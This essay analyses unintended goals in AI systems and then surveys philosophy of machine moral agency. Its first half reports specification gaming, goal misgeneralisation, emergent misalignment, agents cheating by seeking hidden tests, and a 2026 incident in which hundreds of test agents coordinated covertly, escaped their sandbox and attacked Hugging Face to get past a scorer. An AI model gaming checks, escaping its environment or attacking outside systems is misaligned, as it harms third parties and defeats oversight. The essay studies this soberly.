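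### Why this is not malfunction

Samuel allowed one exception to his rule, the occasional malfunction. A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what its specification requires. *Computational Intention* describes a specification as a statement of what a program is intended to do, and uses the example of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 12 and 18 the answer is 6, so a program that returns 3 is faulty. But suppose a user needs the smallest number that both 12 and 18 divide, which is 36. The answer 6 is useless to him even though the program works correctly. He has to ask for something else, because the program has no fault to repair.

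We can draw the same distinction between two delivery vehicles that are both travelling at 10. One has a jammed accelerator, and the other has a computer that is maximising deliveries. A mechanic can slow the first by restoring it to its specification, but the second already meets its own. If driving fast on ice caused crashes and so reduced deliveries, the computer would slow its vehicle down, provided it could detect the ice or learn from the crashes, while the jammed vehicle would keep going at 10.

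The robot that goes to blue gates is harder to classify. In one sense it does malfunction, since it was supposed to deliver parcels to the right address. But unlike a robot with a broken camera, which is not good at reaching anything, it may be very good at reaching blue gates. An engineer could tell these problems apart by moving the gate to another house and blocking the usual path to it. If the robot still finds its way to the gate, it needs different training rather than a new camera.

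## What have experiments and incidents shown about unintended goals?

Moving the blue gate would show what the imagined delivery robot had learned to look for. Researchers have run similar tests on real systems, mostly in games. A much less clear-cut case came in July 2026, when several hundred AI agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to approach.

When a system does something its operator did not want, it may have a stable goal, in which case it should find another way to the same outcome when someone blocks the first. It may only have a habit, repeating behaviour that earned rewards in training whether or not it now achieves anything. Or the operator may have made an error, such as rewarding the wrong thing or setting an impossible task. Finding an error does not rule out the other explanations, because an error can itself give a system a habit or a goal.

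### The upside-down block

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 cases in which a system met its objective as written without achieving what its designers wanted. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which put its bottom face on top and was easier than picking the block up and stacking it.

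Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning method, which found a clever way to earn the reward. They suggest that a better reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to be aligned with the top of the blue block. If an arm trained with this reward stacked the blocks properly, that would confirm the designers had made an error.

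A different test would be needed to tell whether the original arm had a goal or only a habit. One could weight the red block so that it always rolled back upright. An arm with the goal of raising the bottom face might then prop the block against the blue one, while an arm with only a habit would keep flipping it.

The same question arises for a more suggestive case, in which people judged from a camera image whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Training would strengthen any movement that won the judges' approval, so the hand could have learned this apparent deceit without representing the judges at all. Moving the camera would be a good test. If the hand moved to block the new view without further training, it would be harder to call its behaviour a habit.

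### The coin at the end of the level

The reward was faulty in the Lego case, but a system can also go wrong when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers placed the coin at random instead, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

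An agent running through a level will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate alone doesn't show that it is pursuing the coin. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues allowed for accidental collection by working out how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see.

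They also asked whether the agent, which was not seeking the coin, was heading for the end wall or just moving right, so they built levels where the figure could pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. But a second component of the agent, which estimated how much reward to expect, gave its highest estimates when the figure was at the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. Since one part of the system rated the wall highest and the other part did not stop there, it is hard to say that the system as a whole wanted to get anywhere, and moving right looks more like a skilful habit.

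An experiment with mazes provided better evidence of a goal. An agent trained with cheese in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Each maze needed a different route, so the agent could not have got there by repeating a fixed series of moves.

In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up a key was always useful. The researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had. People can do something similar, as when someone starts saving for old age and ends up unable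 to spend anything.

Ambiguity better explains a third result. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. But its training had not indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and a person in the same position might have made the same choice.

### Measuring the difference between a goal and a habit

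Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test, which compares two explanations of the path an agent takes. One is that the agent is seeking some goal. The probability of the path on this explanation is

P(path | goal-seeker) = Σ P(path | goal) × P(goal),

where the sum covers every goal the agent might have. The other explanation is that the agent follows some fixed rule about what to do in each situation, and its probability is a similar sum over possible rules. If the agent earns little reward but goal-seeking explains its path better, it has kept its abilities and is pursuing the wrong goal.

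Suppose an agent makes ten moves on a grid, each in one of four directions. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences, so a rule picked at random would produce the agent's sequence about once in a million tries. But if there are only fifty squares the agent could be heading for, a random guess at its destination has a one in fifty chance of being right, and the right guess would account for nearly all its moves. A direct path to some square is therefore strong evidence of a goal.

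When the researchers applied the test to a small grid, they found a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's former location came from a goal-seeker. The probability was only 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. Calculating these probabilities makes Dung's predictive test for goals more precise. But the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large and complex environments, so it is of little use for testing a language model working on a real computer.

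The CoinRun agent's behaviour improved greatly when just 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to go for coins anywhere in it. The failure therefore depended on training that varied the coin's position too little. The researchers did this deliberately, but a designer could easily do it by mistake.

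### Bad code and bad answers

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model can also learn something much broader than its examples. They took models that developers had already trained to behave well and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a narrow set of examples of computer code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the models then wrote insecure code and gave toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model for programming.

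In the experiment's comparisons, secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code when the examples presented it as educational. So the flaws alone were not enough, and what the examples implied about why somebody would write such code also mattered.

This suggests that the model was playing a role. Someone who puts security holes in another person's program without mentioning them is probably careless or malicious, and a model that has learned to write like that person may answer other questions as that person would. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's earlier safety training. But if the code simply eroded that training, the educational examples would probably have done so too.

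One could compare the fine-tuned model with the same model before its safety training. If fine-tuning eroded that training, the model should become more like the earlier version, whereas if it gave the model a new role, the model might become worse than the earlier version was.

Neither explanation requires a stable goal. Someone in a bad mood may insult everyone he meets without trying to achieve anything, and similarly, harmful answers to unrelated questions do not show that a model is working towards an outcome. A harmful goal would be much more plausible if the model were given a long task in which it could do harm only by overcoming obstacles, and it kept finding new ways to cause the same harm. Without such evidence, the results are better evidence of a surprisingly general learned habit than of a goal.

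### Working for the score

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has studied agents on longer tasks. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), an automated summary of METR's findings, reports that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. For example, some agents searched for the hidden tests used to judge whether they had succeeded.

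The 16% is a share of successful attempts, not of all attempts. Suppose 100 agents attempt a hard task and 25 succeed, 4 of them by cheating. Then 16% of the successes involved cheating, but only 4% of the attempts were successful cheats. The share of successes could be more misleading on harder tasks, because most honest agents fail and are not counted. Working out how often agents cheated would also require knowing how many tried to cheat and failed.

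In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes how its training rewarded such conduct. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but could check how the original responded to inputs. It gained access to the hidden program, copied it exactly and earned a reward. Another agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, although the site offered no way to set one. It took control of the underlying system and changed the time.

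The first agent got its reward without doing the work, whereas the second did exactly what its instructions said. OpenAI had set the second agent a task that no permitted method could accomplish, so that case looks like an operator's error combined with excessive zeal. In both cases the reward made similar conduct more likely, and OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs.

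One would expect that from a habit, but also from a system that was starting to pursue the score. Researchers could tell these apart by setting tasks in which the agent can see that cheating will lower its score. An agent that pursues the score should then stop cheating, while one acting from habit might continue even though its score falls.

### The chimpanzee objection

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that researchers may read too much into such behaviour. They compared research into whether AI systems scheme, or covertly pursue goals their operators do not share, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, were too quick to credit animals with human traits, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. An ape that makes thousands of signs will sometimes make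 an apt one, so an observer who records only the apt ones will overrate the ape's ability.

The objection applies to some of the evidence here. A list of 60 cases of specification gaming shows that it happens in many kinds of system, but not how often, because the list leaves out systems that behaved as intended. The objection applies much less to the CoinRun experiments, where the researchers compared the agent with one that could not see the coin and tested competing explanations of its behaviour. Saying that an agent pursued an unintended goal is also a weaker claim than saying that it schemed, because an agent can pursue such a goal without hiding anything, as the one that collected useless keys did.

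### What happened at Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on these tasks, without some of its usual safeguards, to measure the full extent of their abilities. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that agents could use only the specified weakness and would fail if they got in another way.

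OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and almost all the others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

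Most of the tens of thousands of agents apparently never used the message board, which helps explain why only seven hundred took part. Taking part was normal among agents that knew what was going on. Of the 533 that METR counted as having been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

### What were the agents after?

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to pass the test. OpenAI's technical report also describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked.

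METR's account better fits what the agents already knew. They had found a way to work out the flags without breaking into anything. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way. Many also believed their tasks were impossible and so had no legitimate solution to steal. They needed a way to fool the scorer and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

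The figures on the agents' motives are less reliable. METR used AI tools to sort the motives of 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. The tools found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or records of other attempts in 89, so at least 86 had both by this count. They classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check these results in detail and says that the two motives were often hard to separate. It also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the evidence, and found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Since most of the agents seem to have had both motives, the disagreement with OpenAI may be mostly one of emphasis.

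OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents feared, and they could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out. Their mistake is good evidence that they were doing more than repeating a habit. Agents with a simple habit of submitting whatever matched would have finished quickly, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round the nonexistent check. This is hard to explain without saying that they were working towards a pass and took the check to be in their way. It supports the claim that some artefacts pursue goals, in the minimal sense of "goal", that are not their operators' goals.

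It is less clear whether the agents were trying to pass their own tasks or help others pass. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the others. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That agent thought it had little to lose, but others shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes this taught them to cooperate through unofficial channels too. Helping other agents may therefore have been a habit, even if each agent also had the goal of passing.

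### Misconfiguration, ambiguity and role-play

OpenAI made errors. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the total but 93% of those that the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was almost fifty times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

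These errors gave the agents a reason and an opportunity to cheat, but a different system might have reported that its task was impossible and stopped. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to use the message board. Hard tasks take longer, so a test could separate the effects of time and difficulty by giving some agents solvable tasks and plenty of time, and others impossible tasks and very little time. If only the agents with impossible tasks cheated, the faulty tasks would be the main cause.

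Ambiguous instructions explain much less here than they did with the yellow gem. One agent noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another recognised that the attack was out of scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. At least one agent decided that the attack was malicious and refused to join. The agents may have treated one another's messages as instructions, but none of them had the authority to widen the task.

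Role-play is harder to exclude. An agent that comes across hundreds of others calling themselves a "collective" and asking for sacrifices might continue the story in the same spirit. Many agents had started looking for ways to cheat before they found the message board, so role-playing that story cannot explain how the cheating began, but it may explain why so many joined in so quickly. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same information in a technical note that doesn't mention peers or sacrifice.

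OpenAI has since found that models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when it gave them the instructions and software from its coding product. The result is preliminary, but it is evidence against the models having a goal that they pursue in all circumstances. By OpenAI's description, the instructions and software changed together, so testing them separately would help show how much each contributed.

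A more direct test would be to let agents report that a task is impossible and give them full marks when they are right. An agent that wanted to pass would make the report and stop. If it kept probing other people's computers after passing, a habit or some goal that nobody has yet identified would be a better explanation than wanting to pass.

The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI's review found that out-of-bounds probing increased during one of the runs that contributed to the research model. METR could not question that model because OpenAI has shut it down and says its own researchers cannot use it either.

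## What is an incomplete moral agent?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face made plans, shared discoveries and worked round obstacles. One of them recognised in writing that the attack was out of scope, but carried on. From a human hacker, that statement would be close to a confession. Most people would hesitate to treat it as one from a computer program, though they might find it hard to say what the program lacks.

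"Incomplete moral agent" is a working label, not an established term, for a system that pursues goals with moral effects but lacks at least one capacity that full moral agency requires. The nearest existing term is "quasi-moral agent", which Brey suggests for a machine that can reason about right and wrong and that people expect to behave well, but that cannot be morally responsible. The working label is broader because it also covers a machine that pursues goals without considering right and wrong.

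Engineers and philosophers use the word "agent" differently. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) takes an engineering definition from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, on which an agent has intelligence, ways of affecting its surroundings, and goals stable enough to direct the use of both. In law and philosophy, an agent usually must also be able to take responsibility for its actions, which may require some sensitivity to right and wrong. A machine could therefore meet the engineering definition without meeting the philosophical one.

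### What full moral agency requires

In an example of Brey's, someone finds a wallet, judges that he ought to hand it in, and takes it to the police. On the standard account, acting morally in this way involves four things:

- Intention: he means to return the wallet. If it had slipped out of his pocket at the police station, the owner would have got it back, but he would not have done anything good.
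- Understanding of moral reasons: he knows that the money belongs to somebody else and that this counts against keeping it.
- Control: he could have kept the wallet, and his judgement about what was right made the difference.
- Answerability: other people can ask him to justify what he did, and can praise or blame him for it.

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) quotes a similar definition from the philosopher Kenneth Himma, who says that a moral agent can choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and apply moral rules correctly "in the paradigm cases". To be a moral agent, someone who finds a wallet therefore does not need to know what to do if it belongs to a blackmailer.

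It is less clear whether answerability is a separate requirement. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma holds that anything subject to moral standards is accountable under them. Brey likewise thinks we hold people responsible because they are able to act morally and we expect them to. But he also thinks a machine could be able to act morally, and people could expect it to, without the machine being responsible, since it would have no free will and could not feel pleasure or pain. If he is right, responsibility also depends on free will and feeling, and most of the argument about machines is about those two.

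Whether feeling matters to moral agency may depend on what blame is for. Some philosophers think people deserve blame for acting badly, and it is hard to see how something that feels nothing could deserve to suffer for what it did. Others think the point of blame is to improve future conduct, and a machine might improve when someone criticises it, even if the criticism doesn't hurt. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) argues that even if we define agency purely by what an agent can do, regardless of what it feels, AI systems are not moral agents, because nobody can hold them responsible.

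### Mindless morality

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) proposed calling something a moral agent without first settling whether it has free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this approach "mind-less morality" and apply it to animals and organisations as well as software.

They have three tests for agency, which an email filter can illustrate. The filter is interactive because it responds to a new message by moving it to the inbox or the junk folder. It is autonomous in their sense if it can also change without outside stimulus, for example by emptying the junk folder at midnight. It is adaptable if it can change the rules it follows, as it does when it stops sending newsletters to the junk folder after its user has moved a few back to the inbox. A hurricane might pass the first two tests, but it fails the third because it does not learn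 new rules.

Whether something counts as an agent also depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. The filter's user sees it sort messages into folders and change how it sorts them. Its programmer sees a fixed formula that takes past corrections as an input, so to her the rules have not changed. Floridi and Sanders accept that the filter can be an agent at the user's level but not at the programmer's.

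*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses this point against them, arguing that if a table the program cannot modify controls everything it does, then the program is not a moral agent from the designer's point of view, and the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. One might reply that a complete science of the brain could also find fixed laws behind everything people do. The difference is that somebody chose the program's table. That is a good reason to hold the designer responsible, but it does not settle whether the program is an agent.

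According to Floridi and Sanders, an agent is morally good if all its actions stay within some threshold, and evil if any action crosses it. Suppose a hospital pump learns how much painkiller a patient needs, and the threshold is 5 units an hour. The pump is evil if it gives 6 even once. By a similar standard, almost every adult is evil, since almost everyone has told at least one cruel lie. We could choose a more forgiving threshold, such as a limit on the total harm an agent does, but then calling the pump good would mean little more than that it had stayed within limits people set.

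Floridi and Sanders also separate accountability from responsibility. For them, an agent is accountable for something good or evil if the agent is its source. To be responsible as well, the agent must have the relevant intentional states, such as meaning to do harm. A dog that bites a child is accountable for the bite, but it is responsible only if it had such a state.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that we cannot identify something as a moral agent while leaving open whether it is responsible, because being a moral agent just means being responsible for one's moral actions. She is right that "accountable", Floridi and Sanders's word for being the source of something, is misleading, since it normally means being answerable to other people. But Floridi and Sanders might still be right that whether something is the source of an action and whether it is responsible for that action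 are two questions.

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, offers a better distinction, between deontic moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, and responsible moral agents, who can also be responsible for those actions. An eight-year-old who torments a classmate might illustrate the difference, if we think he acted wrongly but is too young to bear full responsibility. Semler sets much stricter requirements for deontic agents than Floridi and Sanders set for their moral agents. She thinks existing AI systems do not respond to moral reasons, so she would not count the email filter as either kind of agent.

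### Are they only moral factors?

Brey thinks we should judge a concept by whether it highlights what matters without hiding something else that does. He grants that calling artefacts moral agents draws attention to their influence. But it also hides the difference between things that merely cause events and people who act for reasons. We can argue with a person who is driving too fast, but we can only move, rebuild or remove a badly placed speed bump.

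He suggests the term "moral factor" for anything that helps determine a moral outcome or someone's moral conduct. A factor can be positive or negative, depending on whether it helps people keep to a moral principle, and intentional or accidental. If the principle is that people should drive safely, a speed bump is an intentional positive factor. A pothole that happens to slow drivers down is an accidental positive one, and oil that somebody deliberately spills on the road is an intentional negative one.

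Brey's account works well for artefacts that do not pursue goals, but less well for those that do, because it counts an artefact's effect as accidental if neither its designers nor its users intended it. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, so on this definition they were accidental moral factors, like a pothole that slows traffic. Unlike a pothole, however, the agents kept looking for ways round a check that they believed was there. We need a way to describe this difference without implying that the agents were to blame.

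Brey's distinction between arguing with people and rebuilding things is also less sharp than it was when he wrote in 2014. People can often change how a language-model agent behaves by telling it why it should behave differently. This does not prove that the agent understands the reason, because it might respond to any confident instruction. A fair test would give it good and bad reasons in the same tone and see whether it could tell them apart.

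### Must a moral agent be free?

Johnson (2006) argues in *Computer systems* that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. They meet four of the five conditions in the traditional account, but they lack mental states. Even if we describe them as having such states, she says, they lack "intendings to act", because these arise from an agent's freedom.

Johnson still considers computers morally relevant. A computer has intentionality, in the sense that it is directed at things outside itself, and it gets this from the people who design and use it. She had earlier developed a similar idea with Thomas Powers, in which a telephone is directed at fingers, ears and speech. Brey reports that they counted a speed bump as an agent but not a pothole, because only the speed bump has a designer's purpose built into it. They held the designer responsible for what the speed bump does.

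Johnson's account fits telephones and speed bumps, but it fits less easily when a system has a goal that neither its designer nor its user wanted. The imagined delivery robot that learned to look for blue gates is certainly directed at them, though nobody intended it to be. Johnson could answer that the robot's goal still comes from human choices about its training, but, as with Samuel's reply to Wiener, that does not make it a goal anybody wanted.

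Her point about freedom is more difficult because philosophers disagree about what freedom is. If it means making choices that nothing causes, people may not have it. On another view, freedom is the ability to change course for good reasons, and whether a machine has it depends on how the machine works. Moor (2009), in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, asks why an ethical robot would need freedom. People are supposed to need it to resist temptation and selfishness, but engineers might build a robot that is not selfish.

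Moor's answer is persuasive if we want a robot that behaves well, but less so if we want to know whether it deserves credit for doing so. Someone who has never wanted to steal can be trusted in a shop, but we don't usually admire him for not stealing, and a robot that could not even consider stealing would deserve even less credit.

### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves exactly like one, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films and feels nothing. Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. She thinks it could not, and that today's algorithms fail for the same reason. Her argument goes roughly like this:

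1. To act for moral reasons, an agent must value something.
2. Only a being that can feel can value anything.
3. Zombies and algorithms cannot feel.
4. Therefore they cannot act for moral reasons, and they are not moral agents.

Véliz imagines a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. This looks kind, but she says that the person's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason to help. The robot has no idea what aching arms feel like, and it does not want to relieve them. At most, its values are items on a list, perhaps with numbers for how important each one is.

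The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Someone who thinks that moral agency consists in functioning in the right way will reject it, and will say that a zombie who gives to charity and apologises for its mistakes does all that we ask of one another. Véliz answers that an algorithm can only follow stand-ins for moral reasons. For example, an algorithm programmed not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. If the programmer added an exception for vaccinations, the algorithm would eventually meet another case nobody had thought of.

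This worry is reasonable for rules that programmers write one at a time. But language models learn from enormous amounts of text rather than from a list of exceptions, and most would correctly interpret a child crying at a clinic. The worry also doesn't apply to the zombie, which by definition vaccinates children whenever a person would. The argument about zombies must therefore depend on the claim that valuing requires feeling, whatever the zombie does.

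Véliz supports that claim with the case of psychopaths. Many are intelligent and can discuss moral arguments, but they do not seem to feel remorse or sympathy, and she thinks this leaves them unable to appreciate morality. The case suggests that intelligence is not enough to appreciate morality. But psychopaths can feel pleasure and pain, so it also suggests that being able to feel those is not enough. They seem to lack a particular kind of concern for other people.

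Other human cases do not settle whether a being without any feelings could have that concern. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and nobody thinks this makes them incapable of wronging others. Their case is consistent with Véliz's view, because she does not think we need to have felt every kind of pain, and these people have felt fear and loneliness. To test her view properly, we would need someone who understood morality but had never felt anything, and there is no such person.

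Véliz also says that an algorithm cannot object to its job. A navigation system won't refuse to take its owner to work, and a chess program that disapproved of chess could at least switch itself off in protest. In the attack on Hugging Face, at least one agent did refuse to take part, on the ground that the attack was malicious. This looks much like the protest she had in mind, but developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so the refusal may show only that the training worked. An agent's refusal to do something harmful that did not resemble anything in its training would be better evidence of moral understanding.

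### Moral agency without consciousness

Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a being with no experiences could be a moral agent. She thinks a moral agent does not need phenomenal consciousness, the subjective feel of an experience, such as the way a burn hurts. She does not deny that it needs access consciousness, the ability to use what it knows in reasoning and memory. Philosophical zombies have access consciousness but lack phenomenal consciousness.

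She considers four capacities that moral agency seems to need: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Intentional action involves beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything in particular. The belief matters because of its effects, such as leading them to take their passport to Zurich. A lecturer can likewise want a marker pen without feeling any longing. If beliefs and desires can guide action without feeling, then a being that feels nothing could act intentionally.

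Semler thinks that having a moral concept roughly means being able to use it properly. Someone with the concept of cruelty should be able to apply it to new cases and combine it with other ideas. She should also be able to tell a moral rule, such as a ban on hitting people, from a mere convention, such as a ban on wearing hats at dinner. Toddlers are agents, but Semler says they are not moral agents, because they do not yet have such concepts.

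Understanding concepts like equality and democracy does not seem to require any special feeling, but pain is a harder case. A being that had never felt anything could learn that pain makes people scream, that they try hard to avoid it, and that it can ruin a life. Véliz would say that the being still did not know what makes pain bad. This is hard to disprove, but it is also hard to say what mistakes the being would make as a result if it avoided hurting people because they mind being hurt.

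Véliz and Semler disagree less about present machines than one might expect. In her thesis, Semler argues that the language models and game-playing systems of the time had no beliefs or desires, and so did not really act. She adds that they had only minimal moral competence. Since she does not think consciousness is required, her objections might not apply to better machines. Véliz's objection would still apply however well a machine behaved, unless there were grounds for thinking it could feel.

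In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) are also sceptical about present systems, but allow that later ones might have a limited moral agency without consciousness. They think that even a bacterium is more of an agent than ChatGPT, because it constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive, whereas a language model responds mechanically to prompts. Responding mechanically to prompts was a reasonable description of a chatbot, but it does not fit the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

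Formosa and colleagues have a better argument about autonomy. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under oppression, since training imposes values on them. The comparison partly counts against them, because such people are still moral agents, and some come to reject what they were taught. But Formosa and colleagues add that AI systems cannot critically revise the values imposed on them. If that is right, this inability matters more than where the values came from.

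### Between a tool and a person

Several writers have tried to describe what lies between a tool and a person. Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent:

- Ethical impact agents have good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch counts if it helps its owner to keep appointments.
- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design. A cash machine gives out the right money, and an aircraft's warning system tells the pilot that the ground is near.
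- Explicit ethical agents can work out what they ought to do in a variety of situations, even when principles conflict.
- Full ethical agents can do this too, and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Ordinary adults are the main example.

The first two kinds need not pursue any goal. One of Moor's examples is a program that compares dates but stores only the last two digits of the year. It was useful until the end of 1999 and harmful afterwards, but nothing in the program had changed, so it would be odd to say that it had become a worse agent.

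Moor thinks engineers should aim for explicit ethical agents. He suggests that such a machine might have distributed aid after Hurricane Katrina more fairly and competently than the people in charge did. He thinks it would not need to be conscious, since a chess program plays well without consciousness. Véliz thinks that any explicit ethical agent would also have to be a full one, because nothing could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them without being able to feel.

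The comparison with chess only partly supports Moor's argument. We can judge a chess program by counting its wins, but there is no such count for ethical decisions. Moor suggests asking the machine to justify its decisions and comparing its answers with those of good human judges. That was a demanding test in 2009, but language models now produce fluent justifications on request, so we also need to check whether their behaviour matches those justifications.

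Even a machine that passed both checks might be wrong to put in charge. Semler argues that delegating moral decisions to AI systems is wrong, however accurate they are, because it turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. This seems too strong for the hurricane case, since a family without clean water would probably prefer the system that gets it to them. But if the system sent the water elsewhere, the family could reasonably want an explanation from someone who could be ashamed of the decision, which even an accurate machine would not give them.

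According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's 2008 book *Moral Machines* rates machines by how autonomous they are and how sensitive they are to moral considerations. Wallach and Allen call a machine's morality operational when its designers and users have decided in advance how it should behave, as with a cash machine. They call it functional when the machine can itself assess some of the morally important features of a situation and respond to them. A machine can have functional morality and still be far from a full moral agent.

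The advantage of two measures is that a machine can score high on one and low on the other. A program that advises a hospital's ethics committee might be very sensitive to moral considerations but unable to act on its own. A missile that chooses its own targets is highly autonomous, but it may respond only to the shape of a tank. It is hard to say which of the two ranks higher on Moor's list.

### Six cases compared

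The table applies the standard account to six cases. It includes a column for feeling because of the dispute between Véliz and Semler. "Disputed" means philosophers disagree about the case or about what the capacity involves.

| Case | Pursues goals | Acts intentionally | Understands moral reasons | Can act on those reasons | Is answerable | Feels pleasure and pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
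| Thermostat | Barely | No | No | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Disputed | No | No | No | No |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Usually denied | Disputed |
| Young child | Yes | Yes | A little | A little | Not fully | Yes |
| Psychopath | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Corporation | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Usually accepted | Only its members do |

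Whether the chess program acts intentionally depends on what a belief is. On Dennett's intentional stance, the program has beliefs because treating it as a believer helps us predict its moves. Other philosophers think beliefs require particular internal representations, so we would have to look inside the program to see whether it has them. Semler argues that the AI systems she examined fail on both views. But on the first view, her verdict could change as systems behave more consistently over longer tasks.

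A psychopath and a language-model agent may both state a moral rule accurately and break it anyway. If understanding a moral reason means being able to state it and apply it, both may understand. If it also means caring about the reason, the psychopath seems not to understand, and the agent's conduct is at best mixed evidence that it does. One difference between them is that a psychopath has interests of his own, so a prison sentence will matter to him.

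Corporations are the most encouraging case for anyone who thinks machines could be answerable, but they are a poor precedent because they have conscious members, which machines lack. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, notes that people generally think companies are moral agents and can be responsible for what they do, and asks whether the same could be true of machines. A company has no feelings beyond those of its members, but they can understand a complaint, feel ashamed of what the company did and vote to change its policy. Semler points out that a defender of consciousness can therefore say that it still plays a role in the company's moral agency.

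The label "incomplete moral agent" is accurate for children, dogs and corporations, but not very informative. All three pursue goals with moral effects, and each arguably lacks something that full moral agency requires. The label becomes useful when we add what is missing, because that affects what we should do. For example, a child needs teaching, a dog may need a lead, and a company may need different directors.

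### Is a person at the end of the scale?

An incomplete moral agent is not necessarily on its way to becoming a complete one. Children are, roughly speaking, because they gradually acquire what they lack, and adults treat them in ways that help them acquire it. But a dog is not developing into a person, and a chess program that improves every year gets no closer to understanding why cheating is wrong.

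The table does not rank its six cases in a single order either. The child feels a great deal and understands a little about right and wrong, whereas a language-model agent can explain several moral theories and may feel nothing. Ranking them would require deciding how much understanding makes up for a lack of feeling, and there is no agreed way to do that.

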